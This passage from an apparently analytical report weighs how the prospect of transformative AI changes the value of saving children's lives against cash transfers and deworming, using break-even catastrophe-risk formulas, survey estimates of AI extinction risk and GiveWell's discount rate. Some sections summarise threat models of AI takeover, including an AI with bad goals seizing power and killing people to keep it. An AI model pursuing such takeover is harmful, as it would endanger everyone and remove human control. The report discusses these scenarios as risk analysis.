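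It is hard to say why giving one existing person 800 more good years would be better than creating ten people who each live 80 good years. Arrhenius (2008), in an article also called *Life Extension versus Replacement*, examines two possible reasons. The first is that a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold. If the threshold were equivalent to 20 good years, the ten new lives would add 600 years of value instead of 800. The existing person has already passed the threshold, so their extra years would add the full 800. The second is that an outcome is worse if people in it are worse off than they could have been. If the existing person's life isn't extended, they miss out on 800 years, whereas people who are never born don't miss out on anything. Arrhenius rejects both theories because they have unacceptable implications in other cases.

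Masny (2025), in *Extension and replacement*, agrees that a fully convincing justification is hard to find in the literature and proposes a new one that also covers animals and humanity as a whole. MacLean sees no reason to think a society is better if the same amount of life is divided among fewer, longer-lived people.

Nardo eventually concedes a "bias" towards people who already exist, which most of medicine shares. Doctors don't let a patient die because the money could help another couple conceive. A rich future could create new people, or copies of existing ones, but that wouldn't compensate a child who died of malaria. Donors who give because a particular child is in danger have no reason to be moved by the replacement objection. It does matter if their aim is to increase the total amount of happiness, in which case they should probably be looking at the safety of the AI transition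 instead of bed nets.

### Sharing a fixed future

Another commenter suggested that future society might set aside a fixed amount of resources for ordinary human welfare. Whatever the child receives would then come from other people, so saving a life would only move years from one person to another.

Nardo treats this as a problem only for impersonal views, but that seems wrong. If the people who lose out are alive today, they have the same kind of claim as the child, so a person-affecting view has to count their losses too.

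One better reply is that if 1,000 years for the child means 1,000 fewer years in total, shared among eight billion other people, each of them loses about four seconds. Many people would refuse to let a child die to give everyone else four more seconds, regardless of which choice gives more years of life in total.

The totals don't usually come out equal either, because resources do more for someone who has none. Suppose a person's welfare is the logarithm of their resources, measured as a multiple of the level at which life is barely worth living. If everyone has 100 times that level, an extra person with an equal share gains 4.6 units, while the small losses to everyone else add up to one unit. The gain and the losses are equal only if people have about 2.7 times that level. A society that wanted the largest possible total welfare would keep adding people until it reached that point, where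 an extra survivor would add nothing to the total. In a future where people are rich because there are not too many of them, saving the child is still a large gain.

The same commenter suggested that the amount set aside for people might grow with the population. The child's share would then come out of resources that would otherwise go to other projects. Whether that is a loss depends on what those projects are, which a donor today can't know.

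### Acting without settling the philosophy

Few people are certain about any of these questions. Nardo thinks donors should give some weight to both person-affecting and impersonal views, and Plant and colleagues describe several ways of doing so. The simplest is to act on whichever theory seems most likely. A donor who leans towards a person-affecting view and equal counting would then use the full 430 years, assuming a 20% risk of catastrophe.

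Another option is to average the theories. Someone evenly split between that view and an impersonal one with complete replacement would value saving the child at 220 years, halfway between 430 and 10. But the theory with the biggest numbers has the most influence on the average. If a donor gave equal counting only a 1% chance of being right, and set X to 100,000, it would still add about 400 years to their estimate. This is the problem of tiny chances again, caused this time by uncertainty about ethics rather than about the future.

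The third method is to divide the budget among theories in proportion to how likely each seems, and spend each share on the best option under that theory. A donor who is 60% confident that the child's extra centuries matter would put 60% of the money into saving lives, if that is the best option on that view. The split would be the same whether the child gained ten centuries or a thousand.

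## The level of catastrophe risk at which the argument reverses

The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which the gains and losses from AI cancel out. Donors should value saving lives more than usual if they think the true risk is below this level, and less if they think it is above.

### Deriving the break-even risk

Averting a death is worth E + sR years without AI and E + s(1 − d)[aX + (1 − a)R] years with it. At the break-even risk these are equal. E is on both sides, so we can subtract it, and everything left contains s, so we can divide by it:

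(1 − d)[aX + (1 − a)R] = R

Solving for d gives the break-even risk:

d* = 1 − R/[aX + (1 − a)R]

The expression in square brackets is the average number of years a person lives after a transition without catastrophe. In the main example it is 525, about ten times the 50 years the child would ordinarily have left at that point. Dividing 50 by 525 gives about 0.1, so a roughly one-in-ten chance of avoiding catastrophe is enough to break even. The break-even risk of catastrophe is therefore about 90%.

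E cancels because the child lives through the ten years before the transition in either case. The chance of surviving until the transition, s, cancels because someone who dies before it neither gains nor loses from it. A child who reaches the transition gains 370 years on average at a 20% risk of catastrophe and loses 24 at a 95% risk. If only half of saved children lived that long, the average across all saved children would be a gain of 185 years at the lower risk and a loss of 12 at the higher. So doubts about whether saved children survive to adulthood affect how much AI changes the estimate, but not whether it raises or lowers it.

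This holds only for survival up to the arrival of AI. If the treatments come years later, the chance of surviving until then is part of a, the chance of access, which doesn't cancel.

The date of the transition still has a small effect, because it determines how many ordinary years the child has left to lose. If it comes in 40 years instead of ten, the child has only 20 ordinary years left, and the break-even risk rises from 90% to 96%.

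### Break-even risks for a child and a 70-year-old

The table applies the formula to the child, who is 15 at the transition, and to someone who is 70 at the transition and would ordinarily live another ten years. Both have a 50% chance of getting the benefit.

| What a good transition offers | Child (R = 50) | 70-year-old (R = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more years, all counted equally | 90% | 98% |
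| 1,000 more years, logarithm of lifetime welfare | 48% | 91% |
| 1,000 more years, 3% yearly discount | 13% | 59% |
| 20 years beyond an ordinary lifespan, all counted equally | 17% | 50% |
| An ordinary lifespan, with each year worth 3.4 ordinary years | 55% | 55% |

With the logarithm, living from 15 to 65 adds 1.47 (the natural logarithm of 65 ÷ 15), and living to 1,015 adds 4.21. The average is 2.84, so the argument reverses at a catastrophe risk of 48% (1 − 1.47 ÷ 2.84). With the discount, 50 years starting at the transition are worth 25.9 years and 1,000 are worth 33.3. The average is 29.6, only slightly more than 25.9, so even a small risk of catastrophe cancels the gain.

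The 70-year-old has a higher break-even risk in most rows because a catastrophe takes away only ten ordinary years. The two people's break-even risks are equal in the last row, where AI makes people richer but doesn't extend their lives. Greater wealth multiplies the value of everyone's remaining years by the same factor, so the break-even risk doesn't depend on how many years a person has left.

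A low chance of access can also reverse the argument. If all years count equally and the medicine gives 1,000 more years, the child's break-even chance of getting it is about 1% at a 20% risk of catastrophe, 5% at a 50% risk, and 21% at an 80% risk. At a 95% risk, the child would have to be certain of getting it. If ageing stops but the child's country stays as dangerous as it is now, so that X is 333, the break-even risk of catastrophe is 74% with a 50% chance of access and 36% with a 10% chance.

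### Nardo's 80% chance of extinction

Nardo's odds of 80% extinction, 10% extreme longevity and 10% business as usual correspond to d = 0.8 and a = 0.5 in the formula. If all years count equally, Nardo is right that the argument holds, because 80% is below the child's break-even risk of 90%. Under every other assumption in the table, the child's break-even risk is well below 80%, so the argument reverses.

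This is a problem for Nardo, whose own model uses the logarithm. But the model also assumes that each year after superintelligence is 1,000 times as good as an ordinary year. Adding that assumption to the child's example, where the transition is ten years away, raises the break-even risk with the logarithm from 48% to 77%, which is still slightly too low for Nardo's claim to hold. The claim does hold with the made-up inputs in Nardo's model, where superintelligence arrives in 50 years. The child would then have far fewer ordinary years left to lose, and the break-even risk is above 90%.

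Nardo, however, was comparing life-saving with cash transfers, not with the standard estimate. A catastrophe would cut short the benefits of extra income too. Nardo even suggests that with one year to go, and then a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of extreme longevity, removing a 10% risk of dying from malaria that year would be better than doubling a person's consumption. Averting the child's death would then be worth only about 11 years instead of 60, but a donor could still prefer saving lives to giving cash.

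### Current estimates of catastrophe

Published estimates of AI risk are hard to compare with these thresholds. Some cover only extinction, while others include futures in which people survive but lose control. They also use different end dates, and many allow for the possibility that transformative AI never arrives.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The 1,321 who estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). An audience at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, but people who attend an event about AI risk are likely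 to be more worried than most. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another round of the survey in 2024 and lists its results as "coming soon".

The mean is a better figure to put into the formula than the median, because V falls by the same amount for each percentage point of risk, and the median doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 95% should use 50%.

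The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts made from 19 May to 10 June 2026 by a more recent panel, which included AI experts and superforecasters. The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress was slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it was rapid, meaning that AI could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. A donor with short timelines should use the 10% figure. The panel as a whole has longer timelines. In the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, if it came this century at all.

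Even the 10% figure isn't quite d, because such a catastrophe could leave most people alive. If it killed half of humanity on average, a child at average risk would have a 5% chance of dying in it.

Other forecasters give lower figures. Experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament from June to October 2022, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists the superforecasters' estimate as 0.38%. It also reports that in March 2026 Metaculus users put the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI responsible for about three percentage points. Neither result is very reassuring. Todd found that superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than other groups, and Metaculus users have little reason to predict extinction because they could not collect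 points for being right.

People who work on AI safety often give much higher estimates. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

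| Whose estimate | What it covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | about 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power, no deadline | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Median expert on the 2026 panel | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
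| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction, no deadline stated | about 50% |
| Marcus Williams, September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Individual estimates are less precise than they look. Axios reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk of extinction at 10–20%, but Growiec and Prettner list his estimate as about 50%. Dario Amodei's often-quoted 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction.

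The AI Futures Project is also pessimistic. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to make sure it has the goals its developers intended. They call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of "doom" at 70%, according to Growiec and Prettner, who use that word to mean either extinction or permanent loss of power.

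Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is even more pessimistic. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) reports that he hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade because he thinks AI could cause mass extinction within the next one. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose risk estimate Growiec and Prettner list as over 95%. At a 95% risk, averting the child's death is worth 36 years if all years count equally, so the argument reverses for the child even under the most favourable assumption in the table. It still holds for the 70-year-old, whose break-even risk is 98%.

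But Soares doesn't think disaster is inevitable, because people could still stop the race to build such AI. If they did, the child would live an ordinary life. With a 50% chance of stopping the race and a 95% risk of disaster if it continues, averting the child's death would be worth 48 years of life.

The same distinction matters for more moderate estimates. In the formula, d is the risk if the transition happens, whereas many published figures are for the overall risk. Growiec and Prettner calculate the overall risk by multiplying the chance that transformative AI arrives, the chance that it takes over important decisions, and the chance that its goals are bad from the start or become bad later. If each step has a 50% chance, counting the two ways its goals could be bad as separate steps, the overall risk is 19%, but the risk once transformative AI arrives is 38%. In another scenario, transformative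 AI is certain to arrive and both risks are 20%. Two people who both put the overall risk at about 20% could therefore need values of d that differ by a factor of about two.

Hubinger's estimate needs a similar adjustment because it covers only ten years. If superintelligence had a 60% chance of arriving in that time, a 10% risk of extinction over the decade would mean a d of about 17%.

If all years count equally and AI could end ageing, a donor can accept nearly any of these estimates and still conclude that AI makes saving the child more valuable. With the logarithm, the argument still holds at the surveys' and panels' estimates, but Irving's estimate is slightly above the break-even risk and the estimates of 70% are far above it. The break-even risk is 13% with a 3% discount and 17% with only modest medical progress. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the true risk is higher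 or lower than these figures, and the researchers' mean of 16.2% falls between them.

### Losing control without extinction

Some recent warnings are about people losing control of AI, which is not the same as everyone dying. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment, who now sees "meaningful risk" of losing control catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term". According to Mowshowitz, Christiano said in November that AI might take over within six to 12 months. But Christiano said that "most people could die" if we lose control of superintelligence.

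In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI with bad goals seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He thinks AI might kill people to gain or keep power, or as a side effect of industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually use, so even a slight preference for doing so might be enough for it to spare them.

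Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and very speculative. One commenter found the reasoning sensible but gave no more than a 10–15% chance that AI would care about people even a little. A chance that low would make takeover much deadlier.

If Greenblatt is right, a 40% chance of takeover means roughly a 20% chance that the child dies in it and a 20% chance that the child survives in a world run by AI, perhaps without the new medicine. If survivors lived ordinary lives, the child's break-even probability of takeover would be 95% with all years counted equally, 65% with the logarithm, 22% with the 3% discount and 29% with modest medical progress. If life under such an AI were worth nothing, takeover would be as bad for the child as catastrophe, and the break-even risks in the earlier table would apply. The true thresholds for takeover are probably between these two sets, unless survivors'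 lives were worse than death.

So a donor shouldn't use a probability of takeover directly as d, because that treats everyone who survives a takeover as dead and makes saving the child look less valuable than it is. But a donor shouldn't ignore the survivors either, because they might lose the long and prosperous lives on which the argument depends.

### The "Immortality or death by AGI" model

In 2023 a pseudonymous forum user published a model of the two extreme outcomes, "Immortality or death by AGI", also called *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*. The user, who was born in 2001 and lived in the United States, estimated their own prospects.

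The model combined American death rates with Metaculus forecasts for AGI, which then had a median of 2034. The author supplied a personal estimate of humanity's chance of surviving AGI, which rose the later AGI arrived and levelled off at 98%. If humanity survived, there was an 80% chance that someone would eventually cure ageing, after an average wait of five years. The author ran many simulated futures and counted how each one ended:

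| Outcome for the author | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% |
| Dies because of AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever cures ageing | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before the cure | 1% |
| Lives to see ageing cured | 43% |

In this report's notation, s is 0.9, because the author has a 90% chance of living until AGI arrives. Of those 90 percentage points, 35 end in death from AGI, so d is 0.39. The author lives to see the cure in 43 of the remaining 55, so a is 0.78. If X is 1,000 and the author has about 45 ordinary years left when AGI arrives, the break-even risk is 94%, far above the model's 39%.

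The author also tried more conventional assumptions, in which AGI arrives three times as far in the future, with a median of 2056, and the risk that it kills everyone falls from 15% in 2023 to 1% in 2060. Under these assumptions, most people have only a 1–4% chance of dying from AGI.

Forecasts have since moved in the opposite direction. The Metaculus median for AGI was about 11 years away when the author built the model and is now about four years away. Rerunning the model with current dates would give a lower chance of dying before AGI but a higher chance of dying from it, because the model assumes that earlier AGI is more dangerous.

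The medical assumptions were the weakest part in 2023 and still are. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* called the five-year average "extremely wild", because experiments on ageing require waiting for people to age. Another reader doubted the 80% chance of a cure, because whoever chose the AI's values might oppose immortality.

The model also doesn't include a separate probability that a cure exists but a particular person can't get it. This omission is large for a child whose family depends on free mosquito nets, though it may be small for a young American. However, the author said in the comments that people left without the resources to survive would count as deaths from AGI, so the 35% covers some kinds of destitution as well as extinction.

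### Why the inputs move together

The calculations so far have mostly changed one input at a time, but evidence about AI usually affects several at once. If AI progresses faster, more people alive today will reach the transition, which raises s. Faster progress probably also raises d. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought rapid progress would make a deadly AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this was because faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

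The conventional version of the 2023 model illustrates the possible effect. If the risk falls by the same percentage each year, from 15% in 2023 to 1% in 2060, it is about 1% for AGI arriving in 2056 and 9% for AGI arriving in 2030.

Ignoring this link can noticeably inflate the estimate for older people. Suppose the transition is equally likely to come in 10 years, with a 60% risk of catastrophe, or in 20 years, with a 10% risk. With the survival rates used earlier, someone who is 70 today has a 54% chance of reaching the earlier date and an 11% chance of reaching the later one. Multiplying the average chance of reaching the transition by the average chance of avoiding catastrophe gives a 21% chance of doing both. The correct figure is 16%, because the person is more likely to reach the earlier date, which is also the more dangerous one. The error is negligible for the five-year-old, who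 will probably reach either date.

The link between X and d can matter much more for the child. AI powerful enough to end ageing may also be powerful enough to kill everyone. Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive economic growth is possible only if AI takes over the important decisions, because human decision-making would otherwise slow it down. In their model, such a takeover can turn out well or badly, while keeping people in charge avoids any risk of extinction from AI but makes growth much slower.

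In the Growiec and Prettner scenario where transformative AI is certain to arrive and the risk of catastrophe is 20%, people keep control in 70% of futures, and AI takes over and things go well in about 10%. Suppose the child has a 50% chance of living another 1,000 years if AI takes over and things go well, and a 50% chance of gaining 20 extra years if people keep control. Averting the death is then worth 107 years. If the child instead had a 50% chance of 1,000 more years in every future without catastrophe, it would be worth about 430 years.

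That example may overstate the link. People might be able to direct AI research on ageing without handing AI control of the economy or the government, and Amodei's forecast of rapid medical progress doesn't obviously require that. But anyone who expects to live for centuries because AI will be extremely capable should also consider what else such AI could do.

Some links make saving the child more valuable. A society careful enough to avoid catastrophe might also be better at getting medicine to poor countries. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, the risk of catastrophe is 10% and the child has an 80% chance of access to medicine that gives 1,000 more years. In the other, the risk is 70% and the chance of access is 20%. Saving the child is then worth about 410 years on average. Using the average risk of 40% and the average access chance of 50% would give 325.

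Because of these links, the same news about AI can lead one donor to place more value on saving a child's life and another to place less. Suppose both donors see a new model and conclude that AI will be far more powerful than they had thought. Each raises their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 40%, and of the child's chance of getting 1,000 more years from 20% to 50%. For a donor who counts all years equally, the value of averting the death rises from 226 years to 325. For a donor who discounts at 3%, it falls from slightly below the standard estimate to about 78% of that estimate.

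As with uncertain dates, an estimator can value a few complete futures separately, each with its own date, risk, medicine and chance of access, and then average the results. Each future has its own break-even risk. If all years count equally and the child has a 50% chance of access, a 20% risk is above break-even in a future where AI adds only 20 years to life, but far below the break-even risk of 90% in a future where AI ends ageing.

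## Choosing among global health programmes and when to fund them

The break-even risk applies to saving lives considered in isolation, but donors usually have to choose between programmes. AI could strengthen the case for saving lives over income programmes, which mainly raise income or consumption, even if it made both less valuable.

### Nardo's comparison of nets and cash

Nardo imagines a donor with $5,000 who can either save a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria or send $1,000, a year's salary, to each of five families in Kenya. Before thinking about AI, the donor is indifferent. Nardo argues that the prospect of superintelligence should lead the donor to save the child, because the donor has been underestimating how long and how well the child will live and overestimating how much the next decade matters to the Kenyan families' lives as a whole.

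In the model, people ordinarily live to 80 and have one unit of welfare a year. Superintelligence arrives in 50 years with probability p, after which people live to 1,000 and have 1,000 units a year. The benefit of a donation is the increase in the logarithm of a person's lifetime welfare.

Without superintelligence, saving the child raises lifetime welfare from 5 units to 80, a benefit of 2.77 (the natural logarithm of 16). With superintelligence, the child has 50 ordinary years and 950 extraordinary ones, or 950,050 units, and the benefit is 12.15. The child would really be 55 when superintelligence arrived, but correcting this still gives 12.15 to two decimal places.

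The cash goes to ten adults, two in each family. Without superintelligence, the cash raises each person's lifetime welfare from 80 units to 160, a benefit of 0.69. If superintelligence arrives, each person gains 50 units on top of 950,050, a benefit of 0.000053.

| Probability of superintelligence | Saving the child | Cash for ten people | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 6.93 | Cash, by 2.5 times |
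| 0.5 | 7.46 | 3.47 | The child, by 2.2 times |
| 1 | 12.15 | 0.00053 | The child, by about 23,000 times |

To find where the two are equal, we can ignore the tiny benefit of cash after superintelligence:

(1 − p) × 2.77 + p × 12.15 = (1 − p) × 6.93

This gives p = 4.16 ÷ 16.31, or about 0.255. On these numbers, anyone who thinks superintelligence has more than about a one-in-four chance of arriving in time should save the child.

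### Correcting the starting point

The model doesn't match the story, in which the donor was supposed to be indifferent before considering AI. At p = 0, cash is 2.5 times as good in the model, because it counts one year's salary as doubling a person's welfare for their entire life, including the years before the money arrived.

If the money doubled welfare for only one year, lifetime welfare would rise from 80 to 81, a benefit of 0.012 per person, or 0.12 for all ten. Saving the child would then be 22 times as good as cash even without AI, and there would be no crossover. Families invest some of the money, so the true benefit is larger. But the crossover at one in four comes almost entirely from an implausible assumption about cash.

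The donor is indifferent between saving the child and giving cash only if the ten cash benefits add up to 2.77. Each recipient's lifetime welfare would have to rise by about 26 units, which is still a lot to expect from $1,000 per family. With that correction, saving the child is better than giving cash if there is any chance of superintelligence. It is 1.5 times as good if the chance is 10%, and 5.4 times as good if it is 50%.

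Any small advantage will decide between two options that a donor values equally, so it also matters whether real donors value giving cash and saving a life equally. GiveWell (2026) compares programmes with a benchmark of about 0.003 units of value per dollar, or 15 units for $5,000. It now rates the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, at three to four times this benchmark. The estimate rose after GiveWell took account of research showing that the money also helped neighbours who received none. So $5,000 in cash is worth 45 to 60 units, while averting the child's death for the same price is worth 134. A donor who values the two equally must value income, relative to life, two to three times as highly as GiveWell does.

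Nardo's claim that AI makes cash less valuable also depends on the logarithm. If all years count equally, a family that eats better next year gains the same amount whether its members die at 80 or at 1,000. Cash spent before the transition therefore keeps its full value, and AI changes only the value of saving the child. In the main example, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, that value rises from 134 units to about 960, which is 16 to 21 times the value of the cash.

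### Adding catastrophe

We can put Nardo's odds, which include an 80% chance of extinction, into the corrected model. Suppose the transition comes in ten years, the cash recipients are 30 years old, and the cash benefits them evenly over the 50 years they would ordinarily have left.

| Outcome | Probability | Saving the child | Cash for ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 80% | 1.10 | 1.20 |
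| Business as usual | 10% | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Extreme longevity and welfare | 10% | 12.19 | almost 0 |
| **Average** | | **2.38** | **1.24** |

Both averages are below 2.77, so AI makes both donations less valuable, but saving the child is still nearly twice as good as giving cash. If the remaining probability is split evenly between the two good outcomes, giving cash is better only when the risk of extinction is above about 98%.

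This ranking depends on how quickly the cash helps. If all of its benefit came in the first year, its average would be 4.2, compared with 2.38 for saving the child, because the logarithm gives the same gain more weight in a shorter life. If all years count equally, a fast cash programme that starts out equal in value to saving the child is worth the equivalent of 60 life-years whatever happens later, while saving the child is worth 115. The cash would be better if the risk were above 90%, the break-even level for saving the child.

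Nardo gives a harder test, in which one year remains before a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of extreme longevity. Nardo would rather remove a 10% risk of dying from malaria that year than double consumption. The risk is 10% rather than 100% because a donation given as cash reaches ten times as many people as it would save if spent on malaria prevention.

Nardo's model gives the opposite answer for a 30-year-old. Removing the risk is worth about 0.014 on the logarithmic scale, while a year of doubled welfare is worth about 0.031. If all years count equally, Nardo's choice is correct. One year plus a 1% chance of about 970 more is about 10.7 expected years, and a tenth of that is about 1.1 years. This is worth about 2.4 of GiveWell's units, while doubling consumption for a year is worth one. The intuition fits equal counting better than the logarithmic scale.

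### GiveWell's discount rate

GiveWell's 4% yearly discount rate, which GiveWell (2020) explains in an internal note, has three parts:

| Reason for discounting | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| People will be richer later, so extra consumption will help them less | 1.7% |
| Some upheaval may prevent the benefit | 1.4% |
| Money received earlier has other benefits that build up, such as less stress and better nutrition | 0.9% |

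GiveWell's discount rate includes nothing for the impatience of donors or recipients. The figures are partly judgement calls. James Snowden, the main researcher, recommended 4%, while Caitlin McGugan, who gave an independent view, preferred 6% but thought 4% reasonable. The 0.9% was a compromise between Snowden, who wanted to cut that part from 1.9% to zero, and McGugan, who argued for keeping some of it, according to their own accounts in *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* (Kudymowa and Hu, 2023), written for GiveWell.

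OscarD's 2022 case for raising the 1.4% relied on two forecasts. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave even odds of transformative AI by 2040, then 18 years away. If the chance is the same every year, that implies 3.8% a year, because 0.962^18 is about 0.5. A survey of 738 experts with a median date of 2059 implied 1.9% a year. After allowing for other kinds of upheaval, OscarD suggested an overall rate of about 7% on Cotra's forecast and 5% on the survey's.

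A higher discount rate matters most for deworming, which treats children for intestinal worms and may raise their incomes as adults. GiveWell modelled those gains as starting eight years after treatment and lasting 40 years. Raising the rate from 4% to 5% cuts the estimated value of deworming by 19%, and raising it to 7% cuts it by about 45%.

Forecast timelines are now much shorter. The Metaculus median for general AI is about four years away, which implies a chance of about 16% that it arrives in any given year. Replacing GiveWell's 1.4% with 16% would cut the value of deworming by nearly 90%. That cut is probably too large because, as a commenter on OscarD's post pointed out, AI could take years to change life in the poorest countries. If it took another ten years, the cut would be about 57%.

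OscarD also proposed that GiveWell use a range of possible discount rates instead of a single one. For deworming, an even chance of a 2% or 6% rate gives a value about 12% higher than a known rate of 4%, because the lower rate adds more value than the higher rate removes. Rethink Priorities thought the idea had merit but had agreed with GiveWell to leave it out of the 2023 review, according to a comment under the forum version of *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*.

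### Why the rate barely affects deaths averted

In a 2020 note, GiveWell said it did not discount the benefit of averting deaths. Kudymowa and Hu found that by 2023 it was discounting health benefits at 1.4% a year, the part of its overall discount rate that allows for upheaval. This makes little difference to the estimated value of nets, because they avert deaths soon after delivery. Averting a death two years after delivery, rather than immediately, lowers the benefit by less than 3%.

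GiveWell assigns a single value of 134 units to averting the child's death, so the discount applies to the wait before the death would have happened, not to each year the child then lives. Applying the 1.4% rate to every year of the child's life would reduce 60 years to the equivalent of about 40.

Raising the discount rate because of AI would therefore make deworming look much worse while hardly changing the estimate for nets. That ranking might be correct, but the risk of catastrophe can't justify it, because a catastrophe in ten years would take away the saved child's later life as well as the dewormed child's future wages. SoGive, which also evaluates charities, objected in 2022 that GiveWell was applying catastrophe risk inconsistently to different outcomes. A consistent estimate would discount both programmes for catastrophe, then credit the life-saving programme with any longer or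 better life after a good transition.

GiveWell's discount rate still appears to be 4%. In January, an anonymous reviewer recommended raising it to 4.3% in *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026). Kudymowa and Hu had suggested the same figure, mostly because they expected slightly faster economic growth. They kept the 1.4% component for upheaval, but with low confidence and after spending little time on it.

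Other corrections could change the rate more. GiveWell assumes that extra money loses value as people get richer, but it assumes a faster loss when setting the discount rate than when comparing incomes elsewhere in its estimates. Using the same assumption throughout could lower the rate to 2.3%, according to Kudymowa and Hu, which would raise the value of deworming by nearly half. GiveWell's current 4% rate applies to percentage increases in consumption. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, note that this is equivalent to more than 7% on a fixed gain in dollars, because $100 becomes a smaller percentage of income as people get richer. GiveWell's rate is therefore directly comparable with another organisation's only if both apply to the same kind of gain.

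### Fast and slow programmes

Tristan Cook's 2022 model, introduced earlier as a case for giving sooner, divides programmes by how long their benefits last. Fast programmes, such as pain relief, help straight away and have little effect afterwards, while slow ones, such as education, produce benefits for years. Cook thinks most of the best programmes for present-day problems are slow.

The model gives a funder a pot of money that earns interest, and looks for the best amount to spend on each kind of programme every year. Each extra dollar spent in a given year does less good than the one before. Money for slow programmes adds to a stock of lasting benefits, B, which changes over time like this:

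change in B = new benefits from this year's spending − λB

Here λ is the share of existing benefits that wears off each year. The model adds each year's fast benefits to B and multiplies the total by the chance that AGI has not yet arrived. It also includes a chance that the funder gets a year's warning of AGI and spends all its remaining money on fast programmes. The model applies a separate discount for other risks.

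In Cook's first example, a fast programme does five times as much good as a slow one in its first year, but only a quarter as much over the long run if AGI never comes. Cook assumes that money grows by 5% a year, with a separate discount of 3%, and that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. If those dates are 2030 and 2040 instead, the optimal spending on fast programmes is higher.

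A simpler calculation with the same numbers shows how short AGI timelines must be for the fast programme to be the better choice. The slow programme's total benefit is 20 times its first-year benefit, which corresponds to a λ of about 5%. After adding the 3% discount, the two programmes are equal when the chance of AGI is about 12% a year, which gives an even chance of AGI within six years. The Metaculus median is now less than six years away. Cook's inputs are only illustrative, but the same funder could reasonably have preferred slow programmes in 2022 and fast ones now.

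Cook warns that the model is sensitive to its inputs and is meant for illustration, not decisions. It assumes that opportunities to do good stay the same over time and that slow programmes produce no benefits after AGI arrives. The second assumption may be roughly right for wages if everyone becomes rich. It would be wrong if poor countries were left out of the new wealth, since an educated worker there might still earn more than an uneducated one.

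### Where saving lives fits

Saving a child's life falls between Cook's categories of fast and slow programmes. The donor pays now and the charity prevents the death within a few years, as in a fast programme. But most of the child's remaining years come later, as in a slow one, and those years could be more numerous and more valuable after a good AI transition.

The table shows how much of each programme's usual value remains if the transition comes in ten years. It counts all the child's years equally, uses GiveWell's 4% rate for deworming, and assumes extra wages are worthless once everyone is rich.

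| What happens in ten years | Cash spent within a year | Deworming | Saving the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Catastrophe | 100% | about 10% | 17% |
| Everyone becomes rich but lives an ordinary lifespan | 100% | about 10% | at least 100% |
| The child lives another 1,000 years | 100% | about 10% | about 1,700% |

Cook's model gives no value to what a programme produces after AGI, so as it stands it would count only the child's ten years before then. To include the argument for saving lives, the model would need another term for the years after a good transition. In the main example, that term is worth 420 years at a 20% risk of catastrophe.

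The case for saving lives over deworming is stronger than the case for saving lives over cash. Deworming keeps less of its value than life-saving in every future with a transition. Cash keeps all of its value in a catastrophe, so it can be the better choice if catastrophe is very likely. In the main example, using GiveWell's figures for GiveDirectly, cash becomes the better choice when the risk of catastrophe reaches about 97–98%. If AI could not extend life at all, that threshold would be about 66–80%.

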